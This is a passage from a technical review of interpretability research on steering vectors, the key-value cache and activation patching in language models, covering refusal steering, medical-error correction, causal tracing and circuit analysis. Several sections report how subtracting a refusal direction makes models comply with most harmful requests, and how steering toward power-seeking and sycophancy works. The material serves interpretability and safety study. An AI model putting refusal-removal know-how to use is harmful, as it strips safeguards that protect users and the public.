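Jumle attributes both reversals to models' weak representation of negation. That explanation may be needed for the reversal without a reference, where the topic has to outweigh the dislike. But when the reference consists of other dislikes, subtracting it removes what the dislikes share, however strongly the model represents it. For positively stated preferences, the topic and the attitude point the same way, and all three references had effects in the right direction.

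The reversal held with gpt-oss and Gemma as judges and under the majority votes. With a larger Qwen judge, every effect kept its direction, but the result without a reference was not clearly different from zero. The comparison uses only seven dislikes in the 2B model and eight in the 9B model.

A user's corrections can supply the steering direction, so nobody has to write an opposite by hand. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) subtract the model's first reply from its reply after the user has asked for changes, then average the differences over many conversations. They rely on the same argument as Jumle, but apply it to removing details of particular conversations while keeping recurring preferences. In blind comparisons on new topics, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1,364 to 1,605. The 40 users were simulated, and another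 language model judged which replies they would prefer.

### Where the model finds "Pepper"

In a separately registered follow-up, Jumle used seven facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B to test which position supplies the name when the fact is in the prompt. One prompt is "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", a second replaces "Pepper" with "Rocky", and the model has to continue "Your dog's name is". Jumle patched residual vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run, at one block or a band of five, and measured how much of the difference between the two names' logits the patch recovered.

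Patching the word "dog" in the question recovered none of the difference at any block in either model. Patching the position of the stated name recovered all of it up to the late blocks, with a sharp drop at block 19 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B. At the lowest layers, this patch is nearly the same as changing the name in the prompt. A late patch is more informative because it doesn't change what other tokens read from that position at lower layers, which still comes from the Rocky run. When a late patch works, the answer depends on what later tokens read from that position in the upper layers.

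These edits are made at past positions, and the fact's own position matters more here than the status field did for the stored decision about an order. The two results are compatible because repeating a name requires only a lookup.

The word "dog" may still play a part in the lookup despite its patching result. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several ways a model can retrieve one of two linked items, including by the pair's position in the text or by matching the item named in the question. The word "dog" might hold a pointer of this kind. Pepper and Rocky occupy the same place in their prompts, so the pointer would be the same in both runs and patching it would change nothing.

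Jumle also blocked the answer position's attention to one earlier token at a time, over windows of five layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of what the statement had contributed, and only in the last window, layers 23 to 27, while blocking attention to "dog" had no effect. Jumle infers that the rest reached the answer through relay tokens, which attend to "Pepper" and include some of that information in their own keys and values, where the answer position can still read it.

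The blocking test alone can't establish this, because the answer position could also have read the name directly in the layers below the window. The success of the late patches suggests that little of the answer came from lower layers, whether directly or through relays. A relay could still operate within the last few layers, but Jumle did not identify which tokens were involved.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a more direct test on words split into several tokens. The experimenters replaced the residual vectors of a word's middle tokens with vectors from a run where the model had failed to assemble the word. The middle tokens were the same in both runs, so any damage at the last token had to come from information the middle tokens had received from other tokens. Each middle token relayed information within a window of two or three layers, which moved up by about one layer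 per token. A similar test on the dog's name would patch each token between "Pepper" and the answer.

Jumle concludes that there is no representation for an added vector to reproduce anywhere except at the name's own position. This is true at "dog", but the model must represent "Pepper" at the answer position before it can write the name. A vector added there could supply the same content for that one token.

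### Shifts computed for each token

Jumle's results apply to vectors that the system averages in advance and adds at late layers. An experimenter who computes $\delta(q)$ separately for each token and layer can still reproduce the statement's effect exactly, as in the document example. Dherin and colleagues prove a related equivalence, in which a change to the MLP weights replaces the context. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to a block modeled on Google's Gemma. Both results require computing the change separately for each token, using the context it replaces.

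An approximation that takes less compute may be enough for some behaviors. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt asking for a trait such as sycophancy changes the residual stream a lot at some tokens of the reply and almost not at all at others. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a small probe to set the strength of one steering direction from the current activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, with coherence matched to prompting, a single-layer vector scored 50 for expressing the trait at constant strength and 75 at variable strength, compared with 96 for prompting.

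Constant vectors did much better, scoring 91, when Heyman and Vandeputte trained one for every layer. So constant vectors can be nearly sufficient for a trait that affects the whole reply. But for several kinds of formatting instruction, one direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect, even when its strength could vary. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test personal facts.

A fixed vector can also have a variable effect if it changes an earlier token, because the attention that token receives depends on the later query. Zhu and Zhu prove this for one attention head with the rest of the context held fixed. Under mild conditions, shifting the last prompt token's residual vector can have exactly the same effect on a later query as adding another token to the prompt. The same shift works for every query that differs from the first only in directions perpendicular to at most two key vectors,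 which leaves at least 126 dimensions free when queries have 128. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from this set. Matching a longer prompt can add restrictions.

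## Refusal, medical errors and other tests of steering

A steering vector can fail because its direction, strength, layer or position is wrong, regardless of what the cache holds. Successful steering shows which parts of a model carry its effect, and therefore what a failed attempt might be missing.

### How refusal steering works

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. Their vector was the difference between the average residual vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at one middle layer of each model. Subtracting it raised the share of harmful requests that the models complied with from 0–4% to 80–85%. Adding it cut the share of harmless requests that the models answered from at least 99% to at most 3%. Each test used about 100 prompts.

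Cheng and colleagues applied the vector at every prompt token and every generated token, so their method edits both past positions and the current token. They used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the vector's effect on the choice of next token. The most important connections led into attention values, MLPs and the output layer, and almost none led into queries or keys.

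To check this, they blocked one route at a time while the model wrote its answers. To block the attention weights, they ran each step without steering, recorded the weights, and reused them when running the step again with steering. The table gives the average loss in steering effect across the three models and both kinds of request. The full effect was about 89 percentage points.

| What they blocked | Steering effect lost (percentage points) |
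|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8 |
| All changes in attention values | 64.0 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs' inputs | 45.2 |

The reductions from blocking the values and from blocking the MLPs' inputs add up to more than the full effect, so the two routes must depend on each other.

Quite different vectors can use these routes. Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama by other methods. Vectors for the same model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they all steered well and relied on mostly the same connections. The study covers only one behavior, which is known to be easy to steer, and one steering layer per model.

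### The constant value term

The importance of the values follows partly from the attention formula. Suppose the experimenter adds the same vector $s$ to the residual stream at every position, and ignore normalization for now. Each value changes from $v_j$ to $v_j + W_V s$, so the output of a head at position $i$ becomes

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(v_j + W_V s) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j + W_O W_V s$$

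The last term has no attention weight in it because the weights sum to one. If $W_V s$ is 2 and the head attends to three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the vector contributes $1.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2$. Any other weights give the same total, so the head adds a constant to the current token's residual stream.

If the experimenter steers only the current token, the term shrinks to $a_{ii} W_O W_V s$, where $a_{ii}$ is the token's attention weight on itself. If the experimenter steers every generated token but not the prompt, $a_{ii}$ is replaced by the share of attention that goes to generated tokens. For a head that attends equally to 100 prompt tokens and 10 generated ones, this share is 9%. Matching the effect of steering every token, including the prompt, would take a vector eleven times as large, and the MLPs and output layer would also receive that larger vector directly.

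A vector that works when added at every position may thus fail when added only at the current token, even if the old cache entries hold nothing specific to the behavior. The failure would show that the edit needed to act through those entries, but not that the behavior was stored there. Cheng and colleagues did not block the values of earlier and current tokens separately, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect came through the cache.

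Normalization makes the term less constant. Current models divide each residual vector by its root mean square before computing values, then rescale each component by a learned factor, $\gamma$. With $r_j$ for the root mean square of the steered vector at position $j$, the added term is

$$W_O W_V (\gamma \odot s) \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}}{r_j}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The direction is still fixed, but the size depends on which tokens the head attends to. Take two tokens with $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 4$. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first multiplies the term by $0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925$. If it puts 90% on the second, the factor is $0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325$. Steering also changes $r_j$ itself, which rescales the original part of the value.

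### A failure at the final token

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, steered only the newest token, and their vector had almost no effect. They studied a finding from behavioral economics that people take different risks after a gain or loss depending on whether it is settled or still on paper. In Gemma 3 4B, they computed a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the gain or loss was settled. The direction ranked the two prompts correctly in 91% of new pairs.

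Walsh and Barkett then added the direction at the final token while the model chose a wager and a level of risk for 648 prompts. They tested five strengths, including one of opposite sign. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength. They conclude that the model represents the distinction but does not use it for these choices. They also say that distinguishing this explanation from others would require tests at other layers and at all positions.

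The constant value term is one reason to try steering at all positions, but other evidence suggests that the direction has little to do with wagers. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the difference in the wager (correlation 0.07). When the experimenters asked whether an outcome was settled, strong steering with a similar vector raised the rate of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%.

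### Medical errors that a probe can detect

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, made a much broader attempt to correct errors using a readable signal. Llama-3.1-8B answered each multiple-choice medical question ten times. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it followed a long chain of reasoning and the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts.

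A linear probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The signal is weak, since always guessing "other" would score 66.7% and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. A probe that separated overthinking errors from correct answers did better, at 81.5%.

Liu tried 29 fixed linear edits on a test set of 1,273 questions, varying the direction, the strength and the number of layers. None reliably improved accuracy. The table shows some of them, along with two other kinds of edit.

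| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add a vector for the type of error, at one layer | −0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add the direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Add the output of a small trained neural network | +2.8 |

Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, so the edits did affect the model. As a further check, Liu steered refusal with the same code and raised refusals from 4 to 9 on 50 borderline prompts. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B also left medical accuracy within a point of the baseline.

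Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the overthinking vector, measured by squared length, lies along the direction shared by all types of error. The refusal vector has almost no overlap with that shared direction, and Liu suggests that this difference might predict which behaviors respond to steering. However, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also barely overlap with it, and random directions rarely steer anything. The damage from removing the overthinking direction is better evidence of overlap, though Liu notes that the direction might itself be necessary for correct reasoning.

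The neural network's gain suggests that using only fixed vectors was part of the problem. Liu trained the network on the same examples, but it computes a different change for each residual vector it receives. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

Timing may also matter. At the end of the question, a probe could barely detect that the model would overthink. Its balanced accuracy was 54.4%, where chance is 50%, compared with 62.3% at the end of the response. The signal arises mostly while the model writes, so a vector recorded after a finished mistake may not be the right one to add during the reasoning that leads to it. However, vectors recorded at the end of the prompt did no better. The cache is another possible explanation, since a mistaken step remains in both the text and the cache once the model has written it. Liu did not exchange any cache entries, and the results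 do not favor this explanation over the others.

### The angle between detection and control

A direction that separates two groups perfectly can still be the wrong one to add when steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 real entities and 50 made-up ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 upward, but the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about made-up entities.

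They built two directions from rows of the unembedding matrix. The detection direction was the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction was the average for words such as "cannot" minus the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, so a step of length 1 along the detection direction moves the residual vector only 0.12 along the refusal direction. In three other models the cosine ranged from 0.13 to 0.20.

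Computing a detection direction from the model's activations instead gave a cosine of −0.06 with refusal, and adding that direction made the model invent more answers. The two detection directions were nearly perpendicular, although both separated real from made-up entities almost perfectly. Many directions can reveal the same fact, so a failure with one of them is little evidence about the rest.

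A single direction did both jobs for output format. Gemma normally wraps JSON in a code block. Galeone and colleagues took the unembedding row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the code-block marker and added the result in layers 20 to 25. This removed the code block in every test, while none of 100 random directions did.

Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a small angle predicts successful steering. A format direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refuses questions about made-up entities without steering. Observability and controllability concern everything that one can measure or change, not only the two chosen vectors used to compute the angle.

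Galeone and colleagues also tried rotating the detection direction 15° toward refusal:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos 15^{\circ}\, d_{\text{det}} + \sin 15^{\circ}\, d_{\perp}$$

where $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{det}}$, scaled to length one. This triples the cosine with refusal, from 0.12 to about 0.37. On new questions, steering with the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with 30 questions in each group. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real entities.

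The comparison was with no steering, so it does not show that the rotation helped. In an earlier test with 20 made-up entities, the refusal rate was 60% at baseline, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one. The last two rates differ by one question. Even so, the results show that changing the vector can make the model refuse when it has the information it needs to do so.

### Drawing attention away from the context

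Steering can also make a model behave as if it had lost information that is still in its cache. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, call the cause attention rerouting. They studied fixed vectors added to a head's queries, which act only through the attention weights. As in the earlier example of swapping two answers, adding such a vector $r$ changes the relative scores of positions $j$ and $m$ in proportion to $r \cdot (k_j - k_m)$. For example, suppose a head gives a score of 4 to one token it needs and 0 to twenty others. The needed token gets $e^4/(e^4 + 20)$, or 73% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 2 relative to the others, its share falls to 27%.

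In one example, Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an arithmetic problem about pizza while steering it toward power-seeking. The model replied that the problem did not give the price, although it did. The cache entries for the price were still available, but the steered queries no longer retrieved them reliably.

Removing every component of $r$ that moves attention would prevent this, but it would also remove the steering. Luo and colleagues therefore protect only the attention that ordinary tasks depend on. For each head, they find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention on a collection of such tasks. They then take the differences between the keys of these tokens and the keys of the remaining tokens, and find the few directions $U$ that account for 90% of the size of those differences. The new vector leaves these directions out:

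$$\tilde r = (I - U U^{\top})\, r$$

They make this correction only in the 20% of heads where the original vector disturbs attention most. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the intended behaviors in the first two rows and unrelated abilities in the others.

| Test | No steering | Original vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
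| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems, GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |

The correction also helped with long prompts. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up facts hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the original vectors reduced correct retrieval from 97.8% to 72.6%, and only 36.4% of the answers had the quotation marks, compared with 88.5% at 1,000 tokens. With the corrected vectors, retrieval was 88.2% and 71.6% of the answers had the right format, without any direct change to the stored keys or values. The poor results with the original vectors therefore don't show that a larger cache resists steering.

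Luo and colleagues did not analyze residual stream steering, which changes keys, values and MLP inputs as well as queries. When an experimenter adds the same vector at every position, the change in the keys shifts all of a query's scores equally, apart from the effects of normalization and position. The softmax cancels an equal shift, so any rerouting comes mainly from the change in the query. Cheng and colleagues found only a small loss when they froze the attention weights, which is compatible with this account. They measured how much rerouting contributed to refusal, and it could contribute little to refusal while still damaging other tasks.

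### Recomputing the transcript at every turn

An experiment can rule out some cache explanations by design. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, tested whether a refusal vector computed in ordinary chat still works when the model acts as an agent. In the agent version, the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before it answers. The harmful requests were word for word the same in both settings. Pinto compared the effects with a ratio,

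$$T = \frac{\text{change in refusals due to steering, as an agent}}{\text{change in refusals due to steering, in chat}}$$

An agent episode takes several turns, and a system would normally keep the cache from one turn to the next. If steering began or changed partway through, the old entries would still reflect the earlier setting. Pinto instead discarded the cache and reprocessed the whole transcript at every turn, adding the vector at every token. This left no unsteered entries above the steering layer to sustain the original behavior.

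This rules out cache entries left over from a different setting, but the cache could still play another role. Pinto acknowledges in a follow-up analysis that a correctly maintained cache holds the same numbers as a recomputed one if the vector is the same from the first turn on. The model still reads steered entries within each turn.

The effect of steering varied widely between models. The ratio was 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.45 in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering away from refusal worked better on the agent, but only 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B. Random vectors of the same size did not reproduce these effects. Pinto also measured how much of the added vector remained in later layers. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the amount in the agent setting was 83% to 116% of that in chat. Yi was not among these models, so its weaker response might have a different cause.

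In Qwen, almost all of the change in the ratio came from the instructions that set out the agent format, and real tool results added nothing measurable. Steering only up to the first tool result produced 88% of the full gain, while steering only after that point produced none. By that point the model had usually written a first thought, which may already have settled whether it would comply. The effect nearly disappeared when Pinto transplanted the steered state of the prompt into an unsteered run and applied no further steering, so that state was not enough by itself.

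### Telling the explanations apart

None of the failed attempts on wagers, medical errors or made-up entities swapped old cache entries. Separating the possible causes requires changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation for the failure | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Another vector of the same size works at the same layer and token |
| Wrong layer | The same vector works at another layer |
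| Wrong strength | The same vector works at another strength, and the text stays coherent |
| Wrong token | The same vector works at a different generated token, with the prompt's entries unchanged |
| Dependence on the cache | A wide range of current-token edits fail or wear off, while exchanging old entries changes the behavior |

One way to look for a better direction is to copy in the model's own activation from a prompt that produces the behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this at one token and one block, though such transplants can fail too. Changing the layer needs some care, because an edit at a lower layer also alters more of the cache.

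Adding the vector at the prompt's tokens as well also changes their cache entries, so it cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the cache. A better test would run prefill twice, once with the vector and once without, and then continue from each cache with and without steering the new tokens. The last prompt token needs the same treatment in all four runs because it produces the first word of the answer. If the behavior depends on which cache is used, and steering the new tokens makes little difference, the cached entries are responsible for the effect.

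The experimenter can also steer a few generated tokens, stop steering, and force the same text in every run. If the old behavior returns with the prompt's original cache entries but not when neutral entries replace them, the original entries were restoring it. This conclusion requires that the neutral entries don't suppress the behavior by themselves, which the experimenter can check by using them in a run without steering.

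## Failed transplants and what they show about circuits

Patching experiments are also the main evidence for claims about circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that together produce some behavior. Researchers usually include a component if patching it changes the answer and leave it out otherwise. The cache makes both decisions less reliable, because the effect of a patch depends on what later layers and tokens read, including cache entries that the patch did not change.

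### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. The method uses three runs. The clean run processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records the residual vector at every token and layer. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer "Seattle". The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single clean vector at one token and layer. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer, the indirect effect of that vector is

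$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of these points. The other effective site was the final token in the last layers, where the model is about to produce the answer.

A simplified model shows why there are two sites. Suppose the final token reads the subject's cache entries only at layer 20 and receives 4 from a clean entry and 0 from a corrupted one. The table shows what the final token ends up with when the experimenter restores one vector in the corrupted run.

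| Restored vector | At the input of layer 10 | At the input of layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's last token | 4 | 0 |
| Final token | 0 | 4 |

Restoring the subject's vector at layer 10 works because the model computes that token's layer 20 key and value from it. Restoring it at layer 25 fails because the model has already computed them from the corrupted vector. For the final token, restoration works at layer 25 but fails at layer 10, where the token has not yet read the fact and will still read the corrupted entries at layer 20. A sweep over the final token alone would therefore find no effect in the lower layers, but a sweep over earlier positions can detect information that later tokens will read from the cache.

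Meng and colleagues also tested which components write this information. They restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring those in higher layers mostly still worked. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies it to the final token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a different result for Qwen-based models, where early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

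### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds the vectors that can restore an answer, but it does not directly show at which layers the final token reads them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested this by blocking the final token's attention to chosen earlier tokens, setting the mask between them to $-\infty$. The block covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which was moved up through the model. Each model was tested on about 1,200 facts that it normally completed correctly.

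Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. Information about the kind of fact requested thus seems to reach the final token before information about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention across windows of layers because a block at one layer misses information that crossed at a lower layer. Information can also reach the final token through relay tokens, as in the test with the dog's name, so a small effect does not rule out that the output at the final token depends on that information.

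They tested the writing of the entries separately, by replacing the subject's keys and values in later attention layers with ones computed from its early-layer vectors, before most of the layers had processed the subject. Without this replacement, at least one attention block's output at the final token ranked the right answer first in 68% of GPT-2's cases. The replacement lowered that rate by up to 50%. Doing the same at other tokens had less effect, so the layers that process the subject must add much of the information that attention at the final token later retrieves.

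### A transplant at the final prompt token

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve transplanted the final token's vector between prompts that differed only in earlier tokens. Each prompt gives ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and ends with a new word to translate. A shuffled version pairs the same words wrongly, so "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

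The experimenters ran the shuffled prompt and, after a single layer, replaced the final token's residual vector with the one from the correct prompt. They compared this with adding a function vector, the average output of a few influential attention heads on correct prompts. For each model, they chose one task, layer and strength because the function vector worked well with those settings. They intervened after layer 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test used 64 new prompts.

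The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, scaled so that 1 is the gain from replacing the final token's vector after the chosen layer and after every later layer.

| Edit at the final token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's vector, after every layer from the chosen one | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's vector, after the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
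| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, at the same size as the first | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector of that size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The single transplant did almost nothing because all the earlier tokens' cache entries still came from the shuffled prompt, and the final token could attend to them in every layer above the edit. Replacing the vector after every layer overwrites whatever attention retrieves from those entries. This includes the last layer, so the first answer token gets exactly the probabilities it has under the correct prompt. The success of the all-layer transplant therefore measures the difference between the two prompts and does not show where the task information is stored.

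The single transplant may have failed because the final token contained little information about the task after seven or eight layers, rather than because of the shuffled entries. The difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' vectors had a median length of only 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, compared with 210.8 and 20.2 for the function vectors. A transplant at a higher layer might have worked, once attention had moved information from the examples to the final token. Juan and colleagues successfully transplanted parts of a vector at the final position of an arithmetic problem, but at layer 43 of 48. Shih and colleagues didn't try single transplants at other layers or exchange the earlier tokens' entries, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

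The results rule out the idea that these function vectors work by recreating the activation the model naturally has at that token and layer. The natural activation was ineffective there, and so was a function vector of natural size. But the task could still be represented at an earlier token or another layer, spread over several activations, or constructed only in later layers.

A further test makes it less likely that the model quickly turns the function vector into a stored task. Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Across 14 vectors, subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late, after layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. Until then, the effect still depended on the vector.

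### An edit that later tokens use

A single edit at one token can work well if later tokens get the relevant information from it. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. Each state includes a bit whose value depends on the order of the moves. They left the written token for the current bit unchanged but edited its residual vector at layer 12 to represent the opposite value.

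The model then had to predict the next bit, which depends on the current state and the next move. It gave the bit that follows from the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the experimenters changed the next move, the prediction changed with it. The edit therefore gave the model a state to compute with, rather than merely favoring one answer.

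Since the model makes its prediction at a later token and the text is fixed, the edit must act through the cache. Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the predicting token to the edited one, removed 94% of the effect. Under the second set, blocking any single connection removed no more than about 24%, but blocking four together removed 69%.

Function-vector steering produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes to the residual stream had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, so interventions can have similar success rates without making the same internal change.

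### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

Researchers often describe an attention head as carrying an operation, such as addition, because removing the head damages the behavior and a probe can read the operation from its output. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such outputs can carry the operation into another prompt. Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, and Mistral-7B on five kinds of problem (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times), and ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

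Quirke first set heads' outputs to zero to find the heads that mattered more for one kind of task than for the others, then used probes to test what information the outputs contained. The repair test removed a head's output everywhere and restored it only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's. For the transfer test, Quirke copied a head's output from one prompt into another that required a different operation.

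A head can pass the first three tests and fail the last. Suppose it outputs two numbers. The first is always 1, and later layers multiply the answer's score by it. The second is +1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, but no later component uses it. Setting the output to zero removes the answer, so the head is necessary. A probe can read the operation from the second number, and restoring the output brings the answer back. But copying the output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt changes only the unused number, so the model still subtracts.

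The table lists four of the heads that the model needed mainly while processing the prompt. Repair is the fraction of the damage that disappeared when Quirke restored the head's output at prompt tokens. The last column is the change in log-probability of the answer that the other prompt's operation would give.

| Model and task | Layer of the head | Repair | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
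| Qwen, times | 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Only the Qwen head had a large positive effect. However, copying its output from a prompt that required the *same* operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338, more than the 1.209 in the table. The transplant therefore moved something general about the other prompt, not addition specifically. The head is also in the first layer, so its output can only mix information from the token embeddings and their positions, and is unlikely to contain a computed operation.

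None of the heads in the full test transferred an operation cleanly, but the positive controls were too limited to rule out a state that could. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract. In one of the three runs, the model formed a compact state that could override the operation. Steering that state raised the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control.

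Neither control tests whether a head's output can override an explicit instruction in a large model. When the experimenter copies one head's output into a question about the time three hours *before* noon, the rest of the cache is unchanged, including the entries for "before", and later tokens may still rely on those entries. A failed transfer could mean that the copied output contains no operation, or that other entries outweigh it.

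### Separate patches for queries, keys and values

Patching a whole residual vector changes the query, key and value together. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patched the three separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Each image was a row of four panels, each showing a letter inside a different shape. They asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?", and the model's reply began with "Answer:".

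The researchers patched from a source run into a target run that had the shapes in a different order, a different question and different letters. They chose the pairs of runs so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different answer. For instance, if a patch transferred only the answer's location, the model would give the target image's letter from the panel that held the answer in the source image.

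Whole-vector patches at the colon after "Answer" changed almost nothing up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29 they moved the location in up to 79% of cases, and from layer 30 they copied the source's letter. The separate patches explain where the location came from.

| Token | What came from the source run | What the patch moved | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape's name | Queries of 8 heads | which shape to find | 81.0% |
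| Shape's name | Image keys read by 8 heads | the arrangement of the shapes | 83.1% |
| Shape's name | Both of these | the answer's location | 95.0% |
| Shape's name | Image values read by 16 heads | nothing | 95.4% |
| Colon | Values from earlier text read by 16 heads | the answer's location | 87.5% |
| Colon | Queries of 32 heads | the answer's location | 74.0% |
| Colon | Image values read by the same 32 heads | the source's letter | 93.7% |

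At the token for the shape's name, the model compares the requested shape with the image keys and computes the answer's location. Attention heads at the colon then read this location from the text's cache entries and use it in their queries to retrieve the letter. The key patches changed only what the chosen heads read at one token, so other heads and tokens still used the original keys.

Patching the whole vector at the shape's name was much less effective, moving the location in at most 36% of cases, at layer 20. Patching the outputs of 16 heads at the name moved it in 86%. Those heads lie in layers 15 to 21, while most of the heads that read the result from the colon lie in layers 19 to 23. A whole-vector patch in the middle of these layers misses what later heads write and can't change what earlier heads have already read.

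No whole-vector patch at a single token between the shape's name and the colon changed the answer. But when Gandikota and colleagues changed the values that the 16 heads at the colon read from just one earlier token, 47% of answers changed if that token was the shape's name, and 10% if it was the question mark after it. Changing the values from all the earlier text at once changed 87.5% of answers. The location is therefore spread over several tokens, including some that seemed irrelevant when patched alone.

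### Reading circuits and writing circuits

If an experimenter fixes the prompt's cache and patches only later tokens, the resulting circuit explains how those tokens read the cache entries, not how the model wrote them. A circuit that began at the colon would include the heads that retrieve the location and the letter, but omit the heads at the shape's name that worked out the location. Even the longer circuit that includes those heads doesn't explain how the image keys came to identify the shapes, because Gandikota and colleagues computed the image's keys and values once and patched only later text tokens. Li found that a few heads read the conclusion about an order's status, while many more components wrote it.

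In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for residual stream directions that many tasks use during decoding, then removed them at each decoding step without changing prefill. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed other directions matched for number and size. Removing directions estimated from the last prompt token during prefill often didn't cause the same drop. The experiment is good evidence that decoding depends on the shared directions when the prompt's cache is unchanged, but it doesn't show how prefill produced that cache.

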